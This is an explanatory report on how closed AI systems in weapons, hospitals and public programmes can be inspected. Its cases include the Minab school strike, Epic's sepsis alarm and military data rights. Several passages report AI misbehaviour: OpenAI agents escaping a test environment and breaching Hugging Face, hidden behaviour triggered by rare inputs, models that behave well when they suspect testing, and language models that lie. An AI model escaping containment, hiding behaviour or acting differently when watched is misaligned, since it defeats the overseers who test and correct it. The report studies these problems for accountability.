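# Closed-source AI in weapons and other high-stakes decisions: who can inspect it, and how

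## Why a decision system can be closed to inspection, and to whom

A closed system is software whose code, model weights or training data outsiders may not examine. Weights are the numbers a machine-learning model learns in training, which determine its outputs. Most commercial software is closed in this sense. This seldom matters for a word processor, but it matters more when the software helps decide whom an army strikes, which patient a nurse checks first, or what a jury hears about a DNA sample. Many of these products are decision-support systems, which rank, flag or recommend while a person formally decides. That person, and anyone who later has to answer for the decision, relies on a product they may have no right to inspect.

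On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. At least 123 children died, according to a Bloomberg investigation relayed in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that old intelligence, old satellite imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI had all contributed. The military was choosing targets with the help of Maven, a platform from the data company Palantir that ran Anthropic's language model Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). This is probably because the military holds the records of use, and they are secret.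 Trade secrets can hardly be the reason, since the model was his own company's.

### Three kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine thinks*, which dealt with spam filters, credit scoring and similar classifiers, distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and machine learning itself. For weapons and other high-stakes systems, it helps to separate company secrecy from state secrecy, because the reasons for each differ and different people can lift it.

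Technical opacity is the difficulty of explaining a model's output even with full access to the model. Nicholas Carroll, writing in The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence site, describes a soldier whose targeting system flags a building with high confidence. The model may have picked up a pattern of foot traffic or infrared signatures, but there is no line of code anyone could point to as the cause.

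A model can remain hard to inspect even when its weights are public. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small detector networks to tell the lies of four open-weight language models from their honest answers, using the models' internal activations (the values a network computes between input and output). With the most data and the deepest access, the detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They averaged 0.67 on other kinds of lie. The researchers could see every number in the models but still had no general account of what lying looks like inside them. Progress has to come from research on interpreting models and, in the meantime, from testing.

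Proprietary opacity is the lack of access that results when a supplier owns a system and withholds its contents. A contract, a statute or a court order can end it without any scientific advance. Even if a supplier's engineers worked out exactly why their model flagged that building, the army using it would learn the reason only if the supplier chose or was required to share it. The Defense Innovation Unit, which connects the Pentagon with Silicon Valley, asked vendors to fill in worksheets on responsible AI. Its 2022 review found that they tended to leave out sensitive information and even basic details of how their algorithms worked, according to *The Business of Military AI*, a report by Toh and Ayoub (2026) for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University.

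Classification is government secrecy that bars outsiders from a system or from records of its use. Outsiders can inspect the material if the government declassifies it, and overseers can inspect it if they have security clearance. A supplier's willingness to share the system does not remove the restriction, and neither does a better theory of neural networks.

The technical illiteracy that Burrell describes makes all of this worse, since a right to inspect is little use to an office where nobody can read the material. The 2022 review also found that the Pentagon lacked "appropriate personnel or tools" to assess whether vendors complied.

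### The double and the triple black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, gave the best-known account of how these obstacles combine. She argues in Just Security that national security decisions are already made in a black box, because the executive classifies heavily, the courts largely defer to it, and Congress has few staff and limited expertise. Using AI that nobody can readily explain in that process creates a "double black box", in which overseers cannot see the decision and the officials who make it cannot fully see how they reached it.

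*Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from Deeks's 2025 book, describes the consequences for government lawyers. A lawyer reviewing an operation can ask a human policymaker which factors weighed in the decision, but has a harder time learning this from an algorithm. The lawyer also needs to know whether anyone obtained the training data unlawfully, for instance without a warrant. That is hard to trace when government scientists trained the algorithm, and harder when a contractor did. Blame is also hard to assign, a problem Deeks calls "double unaccountability". Outsiders often cannot tell whether the Defense Department or the CIA carried out a drone strike, and AI adds developers and trainers to the list of people who may have been at fault.

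Deeks's metaphor blurs the difference between having access to a model's internals and being able to interpret them. She writes that users and even programmers generally cannot access an algorithm's internal processes. But a programmer at the company that built the model usually has every weight and lacks only an interpretation of them. A Pentagon analyst may lack both, and a better contract would help the analyst but not the programmer. Deeks does discuss contractors, but her metaphor has no separate place for them.

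Toh and Ayoub argue that relying on proprietary AI risks turning the double black box into a triple one. Their third box includes the contracts as well as the code. Public databases record transactions but contain little information about their purpose or whether the vendor delivered. Records of purchases through resellers do not consistently name the original developer. About half of the Pentagon's other transaction agreements, which are exempt from many ordinary procurement rules, go to groups of companies, and some of these groups never disclose all their members. Vendors have also invoked intellectual property law and confidentiality agreements to make agencies withhold information, and the Freedom of Information Act has broad exemptions for trade secrets. All three kinds of opacity now routinely occur together. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* recounts that in May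 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks.

Deeks and Patel disagree mostly about who could inspect these systems. Deeks proposes a statute requiring reports to Congress, modelled in part on the rules for covert action, and counts technology companies among the possible outside checks on the executive. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, doubts both. She argues that covert-action reporting assumes a discrete act that can be reported, whereas software supporting battlefield command may run continuously. She also thinks companies are unlikely to act as a check, because they press for faster military adoption and may resist sharing their data or algorithms with the government. She has more hope for declassification review, which has already led to the release of court opinions on surveillance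 programs that were secret for years. Her doubt about the companies seems right, at least as long as the executive is also their customer.

### The ladder of access

There are several degrees of access between total secrecy and full publication. The usual terms for them come from software security. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out which audit techniques each degree makes possible. An audit here means a structured check of a system against stated criteria by someone other than its developer.

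| Rung | What the holder gets | What the holder can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Descriptions and test results that the supplier selects | Check claims for gaps and contradictions |
| Query access ("black-box") | Outputs for inputs of the holder's choosing | Measure error rates, hunt for failures by trial |
| Partial internals ("grey-box") | Some internal values, such as the probabilities behind an answer | Guide the hunt for failures |
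| Inside access ("white-box") | Weights, activations, and the ability to retrain the model | Run stronger attacks, study mechanisms, look for dormant capabilities |
| Training data and development records | Data, source code, methods, internal test findings | Trace a fault to a dataset or a design choice |

The last row describes a separate kind of access, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access. An auditor can have the complete model without it, or a full set of development records without the model. Time also matters, so Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, grade access by model, information and duration together. They note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

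How much access an inspector needs depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues tested this on small classifiers they had built, varying the detector's access, number of queries and size. One task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. For detectors of reasonable size, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Deeper access added little because the quantity is a difference between two averages of outputs, so it can be estimated from outputs alone. In another task, the detector had to catch a developer who answered a query with the model's response to a different input. A detector that saw only the final yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, however many queries it had, and useful gains came only from deeper access. These were toy models with five input features, so the effect sizes may not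 carry over to a targeting system. Such cheating should still be hard to detect from predictions alone, because a fabricated answer can look exactly like a real one.

Independent testers can usually only query a system. Casper and colleagues found that known voluntary audits of leading models had involved little beyond querying. Two years later, Charnock and colleagues described much the same situation, though testers had gained some time and some access to models' written reasoning. The public can query a commercial chatbot as a customer but can't query a classified system, and often can't see documents about it either. A buyer can run the product, and its data rights (the contractual or statutory rights to use, examine and share a supplier's software and technical data) determine what else it may see. Regulators mostly read what developers file, and the duty to file can be narrow. California's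 SB 53 makes developers report only "critical safety incidents", which Goyal and colleagues describe as confined to death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk.

Investigators get the access they can negotiate, unless a law gives them more. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers conducted the only external inquiry. They spent six days in OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. Courts have the widest formal powers, since a judge can order disclosure of anything on either ladder, but they almost never examine the conduct of war.

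### The case for closure

Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the stronger an auditor's access, the closer the auditor comes to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. Auditors want access for that reason, but a supplier or an army that grants it risks letting someone else copy its system.

The first reason to close a decision system is to keep adversaries from inspecting it. Inside access lets an auditor find a model's failures faster and more reliably than queries do, and it would do the same for an enemy. With the weights of a target-recognition model, a hostile army could search on its own computers until it found camouflage that the model misses. Outsiders have used query access alone to extract training data and to train imitations of a model on its outputs. For the most capable models, theft of the weights is a danger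 in itself. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that restricting access to the most sensitive technical material removes assurance about the model, while granting full access increases exposure.

Companies also have a financial reason to keep their systems closed. A leading model is expensive to train and cheap to copy, so a company has less reason to develop new methods if it cannot keep them secret. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, partly for fear that evaluators working inside one company would take its secrets to another. Armies also have a reason to accept secrecy, because it helps them attract suppliers. Congress created other transaction agreements to draw in companies that had stayed away from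 defence work, and one attraction is that contractors keep more of their intellectual property. A buyer who insists on seeing everything may end up with a worse product from a vendor willing to show it.

Intelligence services also keep systems closed to protect their sources. A system's inputs can reveal how much detail a satellite can resolve or whose phone has been tapped. Toh and Ayoub, who want the Pentagon to disclose far more than it does, concede that some of this information may be too sensitive to release.

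The boldest argument against inspecting a system's internals is that it is unnecessary. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as auditing its inputs and outputs, "than direct access to source code". Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but it has considerable merit. A commander can learn much more from a count of a neural network's errors under realistic conditions than from reading its weights. Query testing works on any kind of model and, as Cen and Alur point out, shows how the actual system behaves. In a 2021 US Air Force test, a target-recognition system correctly detected missile threats only 25 percent of the time, a failure that was visible without access to the weights. Explaining it, however, required knowledge of the training data, because the test footage came from a different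 angle. A developer who knows the test can also tune the system's answers to it, and in Goyal and colleagues' cheating experiment, outputs alone could not expose the substitution.

Concerns about adversaries, investment and sources are strong arguments against publication, but much weaker ones against confidential inspection by one trustworthy party. An article in War on the Rocks suggests keeping systems closed to the market but opening them to trusted government partners under contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors and prospective buyers. Existing techniques let an auditor run analyses on a model without being able to copy it. Such arrangements do not settle who controls the findings. Amodei said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without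 editorial control", but what a laboratory regards as its crucial secrets can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge the risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

### Before use and after harm

People who check a system before use want to know how it will behave across many situations, but they can try only a sample. They need test cases that resemble the real ones, perhaps access to the model's internals, and the power to delay or refuse its use. An investigator after a disaster has to explain a single situation, which means finding out which version was running, what data it received, what it displayed, and how long the officer had to look. None of this can be learned from the model's weights alone. The investigator also needs logs and a preserved copy of the system as it was that day, because models and the software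 around them change constantly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

The Minab strike prompted the evaluation firm Vals to run Claude Opus 5.5 through simulated targeting exercises in November 2026. The model marked an Iranian primary school as a military target in 69 to 72 percent of trials, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). That is a reason for caution about using the model to propose targets, but the test cannot establish what Maven showed anyone in February, which depended on the version of Claude it then ran and the intelligence the military had given it. Only the military's own records could establish that, and Toh and Ayoub note that the Pentagon's framework for investigating civilian harm does not address the role of AI in the decision. In July, lawmakers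 demanded that the Pentagon release its findings on the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, Bloomberg still had to rely on officials' descriptions of the findings.

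## Testing from the outside: a hospital sepsis alarm

Hospitals are well placed to test closed software because they have its outputs and a record of what later happened to each patient. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan used their own hospital's records to test a sepsis alarm from Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health records. More than half of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's software at the time, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

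Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot recognize sepsis while it is developing. The Epic Sepsis Model is a decision-support system that helps them by computing a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes, using data in the electronic record. When the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, the system alerts staff.

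The Michigan researchers tested a version that used penalized logistic regression, which multiplies each input, such as a pulse rate or laboratory result, by a fixed coefficient, adds the products and converts the sum into a risk. The penalty keeps the coefficients small during training so that the model does not fit chance patterns in its training data. Anyone with the coefficients could calculate a patient's score by hand, so the obstacle for outsiders was mainly Epic's ownership of the model. The researchers could still test it because they needed only the medical records and the scores the software had produced.

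### What the Michigan team measured

Karandeep Singh and his colleagues, who published the study in JAMA Internal Medicine, examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as involving sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if the record contained a sepsis diagnosis together with two signs of inflammation throughout the body and one of a failing organ, all within six hours. By that standard, 2,552 stays, or 7 percent, involved sepsis. The team left out alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in, since those could not have helped anyone.

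The team measured how well the scores separated the patients using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen stay with sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. Random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's information sheet listed figures from 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan team measured 0.63, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.64, a shortfall far too large to be sampling error.

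The AUC covers every possible alert threshold, but a ward has to choose one. At a score of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended, the software raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18 percent of them. Only 843 of those patients had sepsis. The alarm therefore caught 33 percent of the 2,552 sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and missed the other 1,709. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right, was 12 percent (843 of 6,971). Even a nurse who responded only to the first alert in each stay would have had to check eight patients to find one with sepsis. Staff who get many false alarms tend to stop responding to alarms, a problem clinicians call alert fatigue.

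Most of the 843 got antibiotics in time without the alarm's help. The alarm flagged 183 patients who did not, or 7 percent of all sepsis cases. Dividing 6,971 by 183 gives about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment the alarm might have sped up. This is probably the most useful figure in the study for a hospital deciding whether to switch the software on, and nobody could have worked it out from the code.

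Singh traced the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures to the definition of sepsis. Epic had developed the model on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and billing practice varies between departments and hospitals. It had also set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by flagging patients whose doctors have already spotted the problem. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. That seems fair, but a hospital could have reproduced Epic's result using Epic's definition and still ended up with an alarm that missed two-thirds of its sepsis cases.

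Another Michigan study, in 2024, compared the model's scores at different times. The model ranked high-risk patients correctly 87 percent of the time when the researchers used predictions from the whole hospital stay, but only 62 percent of the time when they used earlier data, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny*. The researchers suspected that some of the health data encodes what clinicians already believe, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024). This is plausible because the model used antibiotics as an input. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists the use of that input among the likely reasons for the model's poor results. The researchers had found a probable fault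 inside the model by changing only the time window. An inspector with the coefficients could have checked directly how much an antibiotic order raised the score.

### Epic's reply and its second model

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes the company as saying that the researchers tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals do before switching the model on. Epic said the researchers' threshold would suit a rapid-response team that wants to flag more patients, while attending physicians and nurses would use a higher one. This is a reasonable objection to the count of false alarms, but it does not apply to the AUC, which covers all thresholds. A higher threshold would also have missed more than two-thirds of the cases. Epic added that the alarm would probably have found 183 patients whom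 staff might otherwise have missed. That is a real benefit if the staff could have kept up with nearly 7,000 alerts.

The company also said that its customers had "complete transparency" into the model. If so, the hospitals that ran the alarm could see much of it, and the model was closed mainly to patients, outside researchers and hospitals still choosing a product. Singh concluded that medicine needs more regulation of such tools and more open-source models that outsiders can easily validate.

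Results at other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside evaluations of the first version with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. Epic and its critics could therefore each cite studies that supported their position without misreporting anything.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It consists of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and nobody could work out its scores by hand as they could with the first version. The company also stopped using billing codes to define sepsis and adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on suspected infection and worsening organ function. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, a spokesperson said that Sepsis-3 did not exist when Epic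 developed its first model. The definition appeared in 2016, and Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic's development data came from 2013 to 2015. But Epic did not release the model until 2018, so it had time to check the model against the new definition.

The second version also involves the buyer in development. Epic sets the structure and the inputs, and the hospital trains or adjusts the model on its own past patients. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, used about 250,000 patient encounters for this, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). If such an alarm performs badly, the vendor and the hospital can each plausibly blame the other.

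Wong and colleagues evaluated the second version at four health systems, in Michigan, Oregon, Georgia and Ohio, over 227,091 patient encounters. Staff saw alerts from the new model, while the old one ran on the same patients without showing alerts. The new model did better at every site and every threshold. Dutta and colleagues tested the second version before anyone relied on it. The software scored patients at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals for more than five months, but staff could not see the scores.

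| Who measured | Version | Encounters | AUC | Cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic | 1 | over 400,000 (development data) | 0.76–0.83 | | |
| Michigan team, 2021 | 1 | 38,455 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues | 1 | 227,091 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% (fixed) | 7–14% |
| Epic | 2 | three sites | 0.83–0.86 | | |
| Wong and colleagues | 2 | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (fixed) | 13–26% |
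| Dutta and colleagues, Sepsis-3 | 2 | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |

This time the outside results support the vendor's figures, which two Epic employees gave Wong and colleagues in a Teams meeting. But the headline AUC depends on who is in the sample and how sepsis is defined. About two-thirds of the Mass General Brigham encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and it is easy to give most of those patients a low score. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. Using the same patients and scores, Dutta and colleagues got an AUC of 0.94 with the definition behind Medicare's quality reporting and 0.85 with the CDC's.

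Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet. At Michigan, 30 percent of the sepsis patients met the criteria within that hour, and Wong and colleagues had to exclude them. A threshold that catches 60 percent of the remaining cases therefore catches only about 42 percent of all cases.

Testing an alarm already in use is also difficult because its alerts can affect which patients are counted as having sepsis. An alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of how Sepsis-3 identifies a case. Wong and colleagues checked for this effect and found that sepsis rates had not changed after the switch. The silent trial in Boston avoided the problem. Neither study could establish whether the alarm saves lives.

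Outside testing does not remove a bad product from use. As of August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals ran the second version of the alarm, and more than 100 organizations still ran the first. No one had the power to make them stop. Wong and colleagues observe that health systems commonly adopt such tools without validating them locally.

### A disclosure rule comes and goes

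US regulators did try to give hospitals more information. In December 2023 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, finalized a rule known as HTI-1. It covered federally certified software, which hospitals must use to take part in certain Medicare programmes. From January 2025, any predictive tool supplied with such software had to carry 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. These included who built and paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how the developer validated it and what its known risks were. The rule made this information available to "a limited set of identified users", in the words of Healthcare Dive, and not to the public.

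The requirement will lapse at the end of 2026. ONC proposed a new rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and "fully remove" the model card, according to its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule is milder overall, removing 14 criteria and revising seven, according to Vaidya (2026), *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. But it still removes the model card, along with a duty on developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The rule appeared on October 28, 2026, and most of it takes effect on December 28, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

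Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) sets out ONC's reasons for the removal. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams that buy software and check its safety. Their argument is stronger, because how often clinicians open the cards does not show how useful they are to those teams. Many of the algorithms also fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so that review cannot replace the cards.

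The effect of the model cards is less clear. Epic already had an information sheet in 2021, and it reported much better performance than the Michigan team found. Still, a card helps testers who read past the headline figure. If they learn that the developer defined sepsis by billing codes, they know which definition to change in their own test. From December 28, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to ask for them in its contract. Large hospital groups can probably get them, but small rural hospitals have much less bargaining power.

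Records of how people respond to a system can also show how well it works. In October 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, released documents from a lawsuit over a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and human clinical review raised the figure to 84 percent, so the reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. This calculation doesn't require access to the vendors' code, but the public could make it only because someone had kept the records and a plaintiff had sued for them.

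### How many clean tests are enough

The Michigan team could measure an error rate because errors were common. Software that guides a weapon or controls a brake should fail rarely, so a tester with query access may run it many times without seeing a failure. The more runs the tester completes without a failure, the stronger the evidence that failures are rare.

Suppose that the system fails with probability p in each trial and that the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95 percent confidence, the tester needs this probability to be no higher than 0.05. Taking logarithms and solving for n gives:

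n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the tester needs 299 clean trials. For 0.1 percent, the tester needs 2,995. The number is roughly 3 divided by p, so showing a failure rate below one in a million takes about three million clean trials. If one trial fails, the tester needs 473 trials instead of 299 to support the same claim about 1 percent.

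The 95 percent means that if the true failure rate were 1 percent or more, the chance of seeing no failures in 299 trials would be less than 5 percent. It does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the system is safe. That probability would also depend on what one had reason to believe before the test.

The calculation assumes that the system is bad and requires enough evidence to reject that assumption. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, by Cen and Alur, treats every audit as a hypothesis test and compares the starting assumption to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. The choice of assumption matters a great deal. Suppose an army presumes that a system is sound unless testing shows otherwise, and runs 20 trials. A system with a 1 percent failure rate will pass all 20 trials 82 percent of the time. If the army instead presumed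 that the system was bad, 20 trials without a failure would only rule out failure rates above about 14 percent.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and they seldom are. At Michigan, the second version of the sepsis model produced a median of 93 scores per patient. Counting each score as a trial would turn about 32,600 hospital encounters into millions of trials, even though a patient's scores 15 minutes apart are nearly the same. Wong and colleagues therefore reported results for whole encounters as well as for single scores. Similarly, 299 frames from one drone flight provide much less evidence about a target-recognition system than 299 independent trials would.

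The tester must also be able to recognize a failure. Whether a sepsis alarm was right depends on how sepsis is defined, as the Boston results illustrate. But the hospital eventually learns how the patient fared, while an army that strikes a building may never learn who was inside.

### When conditions change

Another assumption is that the trials resemble actual use. Statisticians call a difference between the conditions of training or testing and the conditions of use a distribution shift. One such shift reduced the Air Force's target-recognition system to 25 percent accuracy in the 2021 test. The training data came from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant, and the test data came from another that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test publicly, said the system's confidence ratings still implied that it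 was right 90 percent of the time, so an operator relying on them would have had no warning of the errors.

Suppose the system had first passed 299 trials on slanted views. The tester could have claimed a failure rate below 1 percent, but that would have been true only of slanted views. If one in ten images in the field came from overhead, and the system failed on 75 percent of those, the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.9 × 1 percent + 0.1 × 75 percent, or 8.4 percent. Running 3,000 more trials on slanted views would not help, because none of them would test the system on overhead views.

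The sepsis alarm had the same weakness. The first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Even after local training, the second version needed quite different thresholds at different hospitals. To catch 60 percent of cases, the Michigan hospital would have had to set the alert at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. A hospital that copied another hospital's setting could miss many patients or swamp its nurses with alerts.

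Hospitals can deal with this by testing the system on their own patients and continuing to test it. Next month's patients will mostly resemble last month's, and Dutta and colleagues saw no decline in performance over the months of their trial. Military test offices cannot count on this, because a war brings new terrain and an enemy who tries to look different from the training data. They can reduce the problem by testing under many conditions, but they have to guess which ones will matter. They can guess much better if they know what the developer trained the system on. For example, a tester who had known that the Air Force's training data came from one angle would have tried another angle first.

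### A product that recognized the test

Everything so far assumes that the product behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that behaved differently during tests. In an official emissions test, the car stands on rollers, so its wheels turn but nobody steers. Volkswagen's engine software tracked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the pattern of a test, the pollution controls worked fully. On the road, the software cut them back. The Environmental Protection Agency announced in September 2015 that this let the cars emit up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

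No number of laboratory tests could have revealed this. Researchers at West Virginia University first found the discrepancy without reading any code. They put portable instruments into the cars and drove them on ordinary roads, where the software did not limit emissions as it did in the laboratory. Their measurements showed that the emissions were far too high, but not that anyone had planned it. Volkswagen admitted to the software only after federal and Californian regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models. This case supports Cen and Alur's view that query access cannot reveal a developer's intentions.

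AI models can contain hidden behaviour that only a rare input triggers, so query testing can easily miss it. Recent language models also often suspect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will act in use.

### How much access an auditor needs

Casper and colleagues call black-box access "insufficient" in their paper's title, while Cen and Alur recommend it as the minimum every auditor should get. These positions are compatible, and Cen and Alur say that black-box access is not enough for some purposes. The two groups disagree about how much more access an auditor should normally receive.

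Casper and colleagues point out that a system has far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Auditors who can only query it have to guess which inputs matter, and their results depend on those guesses. Auditors with inside access can compute gradients, which indicate how the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly, and follow them step by step towards an input that makes the model fail. This helps most with rare failures, which random testing might take millions of trials to find. Inside access also lets auditors study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, someone who sees only the refusal cannot tell whether it came from the model or from a filter on top of it, which a customer might later remove.

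Casper and colleagues also warn that test data can reinforce the biases of the training data. Epic's first validation is a good example, since the model learned from billing codes and clinicians' actions and then scored well against them. But the Michigan team corrected the error from the outside by using a better definition of sepsis. The model's weights would not have helped them much, because a logistic regression trained on poor labels still has ordinary coefficients.

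The case for making query access the standard tool is partly practical. Cen and Alur point out that an auditor can keep the same test when the developer changes the technology. This happened with the sepsis alarm, where Wong and colleagues compared a regression and a set of decision trees on the same patients with the same measures. An audit of the regression's coefficients would have had to start over. Query tests are also cheaper, so an auditor can repeat them often and across many products. Cen and Alur doubt that auditors could do this with full access to every developer's training process, because they would have to tailor each audit to one system.

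They also make the legal argument that evidence from queries is definitely evidence about the system, because the system produced it. A suspicious pattern in the weights or a flaw in the training data may not affect what the system does, and a supplier can always argue that it does not. An error rate like the one the Michigan team measured is harder to explain away, though Epic tried to do so.

The newer research mostly supports using output tests for some questions and examining a system's internals for others. The toy classifiers of Goyal and colleagues had already suggested this, since queries were enough to compare groups but not to expose substituted answers. The sepsis studies of 2026 show what output testing can do, with hundreds of thousands of patients and a comparison that favoured the vendor's new product. Outputs are the best evidence of how often a system fails under known conditions.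 Gradient searches cannot replace them, because an input constructed by an auditor to cause a failure carries no information about how often such inputs occur. The case that Casper and colleagues make for examining internals is much stronger for rare failures and deliberate concealment.

Both sides perhaps give too little weight to development records, a kind of access that is easier to grant. In the sepsis case and in the Air Force test, the most useful thing to know was what data the developer had trained the model on and how it had labelled that data. An auditor can learn this from development records without seeing the model's weights. Casper and colleagues count such records as outside-the-box access, but they group them with source code and other material that suppliers guard much more closely. A few pages on where the data came from and what the labels mean would reveal less, and a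 buyer can ask for them before signing a contract.

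## What a military buyer may inspect: the F-35 and the US Army's battle network

Buying a weapon does not give an army the right to examine its software. In the United States, what the Pentagon may examine depends on who paid to develop the software, whether it counts as a commercial product, and what the contract required the supplier to hand over.

### Who paid, and what the contract ordered

US defence procurement regulations sort software into four main categories of data rights.

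| Category | When it applies | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | The government paid for all of the development | Use, change and share the software for any purpose |
| Government-purpose rights | The government and the supplier both paid | Use it freely inside government and share it outside for government purposes, such as a competition for maintenance work; the rights normally become unlimited after five years |
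| Restricted rights | The supplier paid for everything | Run each copy on one computer at a time, modify it within limits and show it to very few outsiders |
| Commercial licence | The software counts as a commercial product | Whatever the supplier's ordinary licence allows |

Congress first wrote the rules on technical data into law in 1984, when disputes typically concerned engineering drawings. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) explains that the government's rights to the data generally depend on who funded development, though the government and the contractor can also negotiate a special licence.

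Data rights are of little use unless the contract also lists each item the supplier must deliver. If it lists the working program but not the source code, the Pentagon can hold unlimited rights to code it has never seen. The law gives the Pentagon unlimited rights to the technical data it needs for operation, maintenance, installation and training, whoever paid for development. "Training" here means teaching soldiers, not training an AI model. The regulations exclude software from technical data, so the rule covers a targeting system's manual but not its code.

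AI models fit these categories awkwardly because a model's behaviour depends on its weights and training data as much as on its code. If a contract does not mention the weights and data, the two sides are left to argue about them later.

The commercial label matters a great deal for AI because most leading developers financed their own models and sell them to the public. A product can still qualify as commercial after minor changes for military use. The government can negotiate for more than the standard licence, but negotiations start from terms written for ordinary customers. In 2025 the president ordered agencies to buy commercial products wherever practicable, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The order probably gets agencies better models sooner, but it also moves more purchases into the category with the weakest default rights to inspect.

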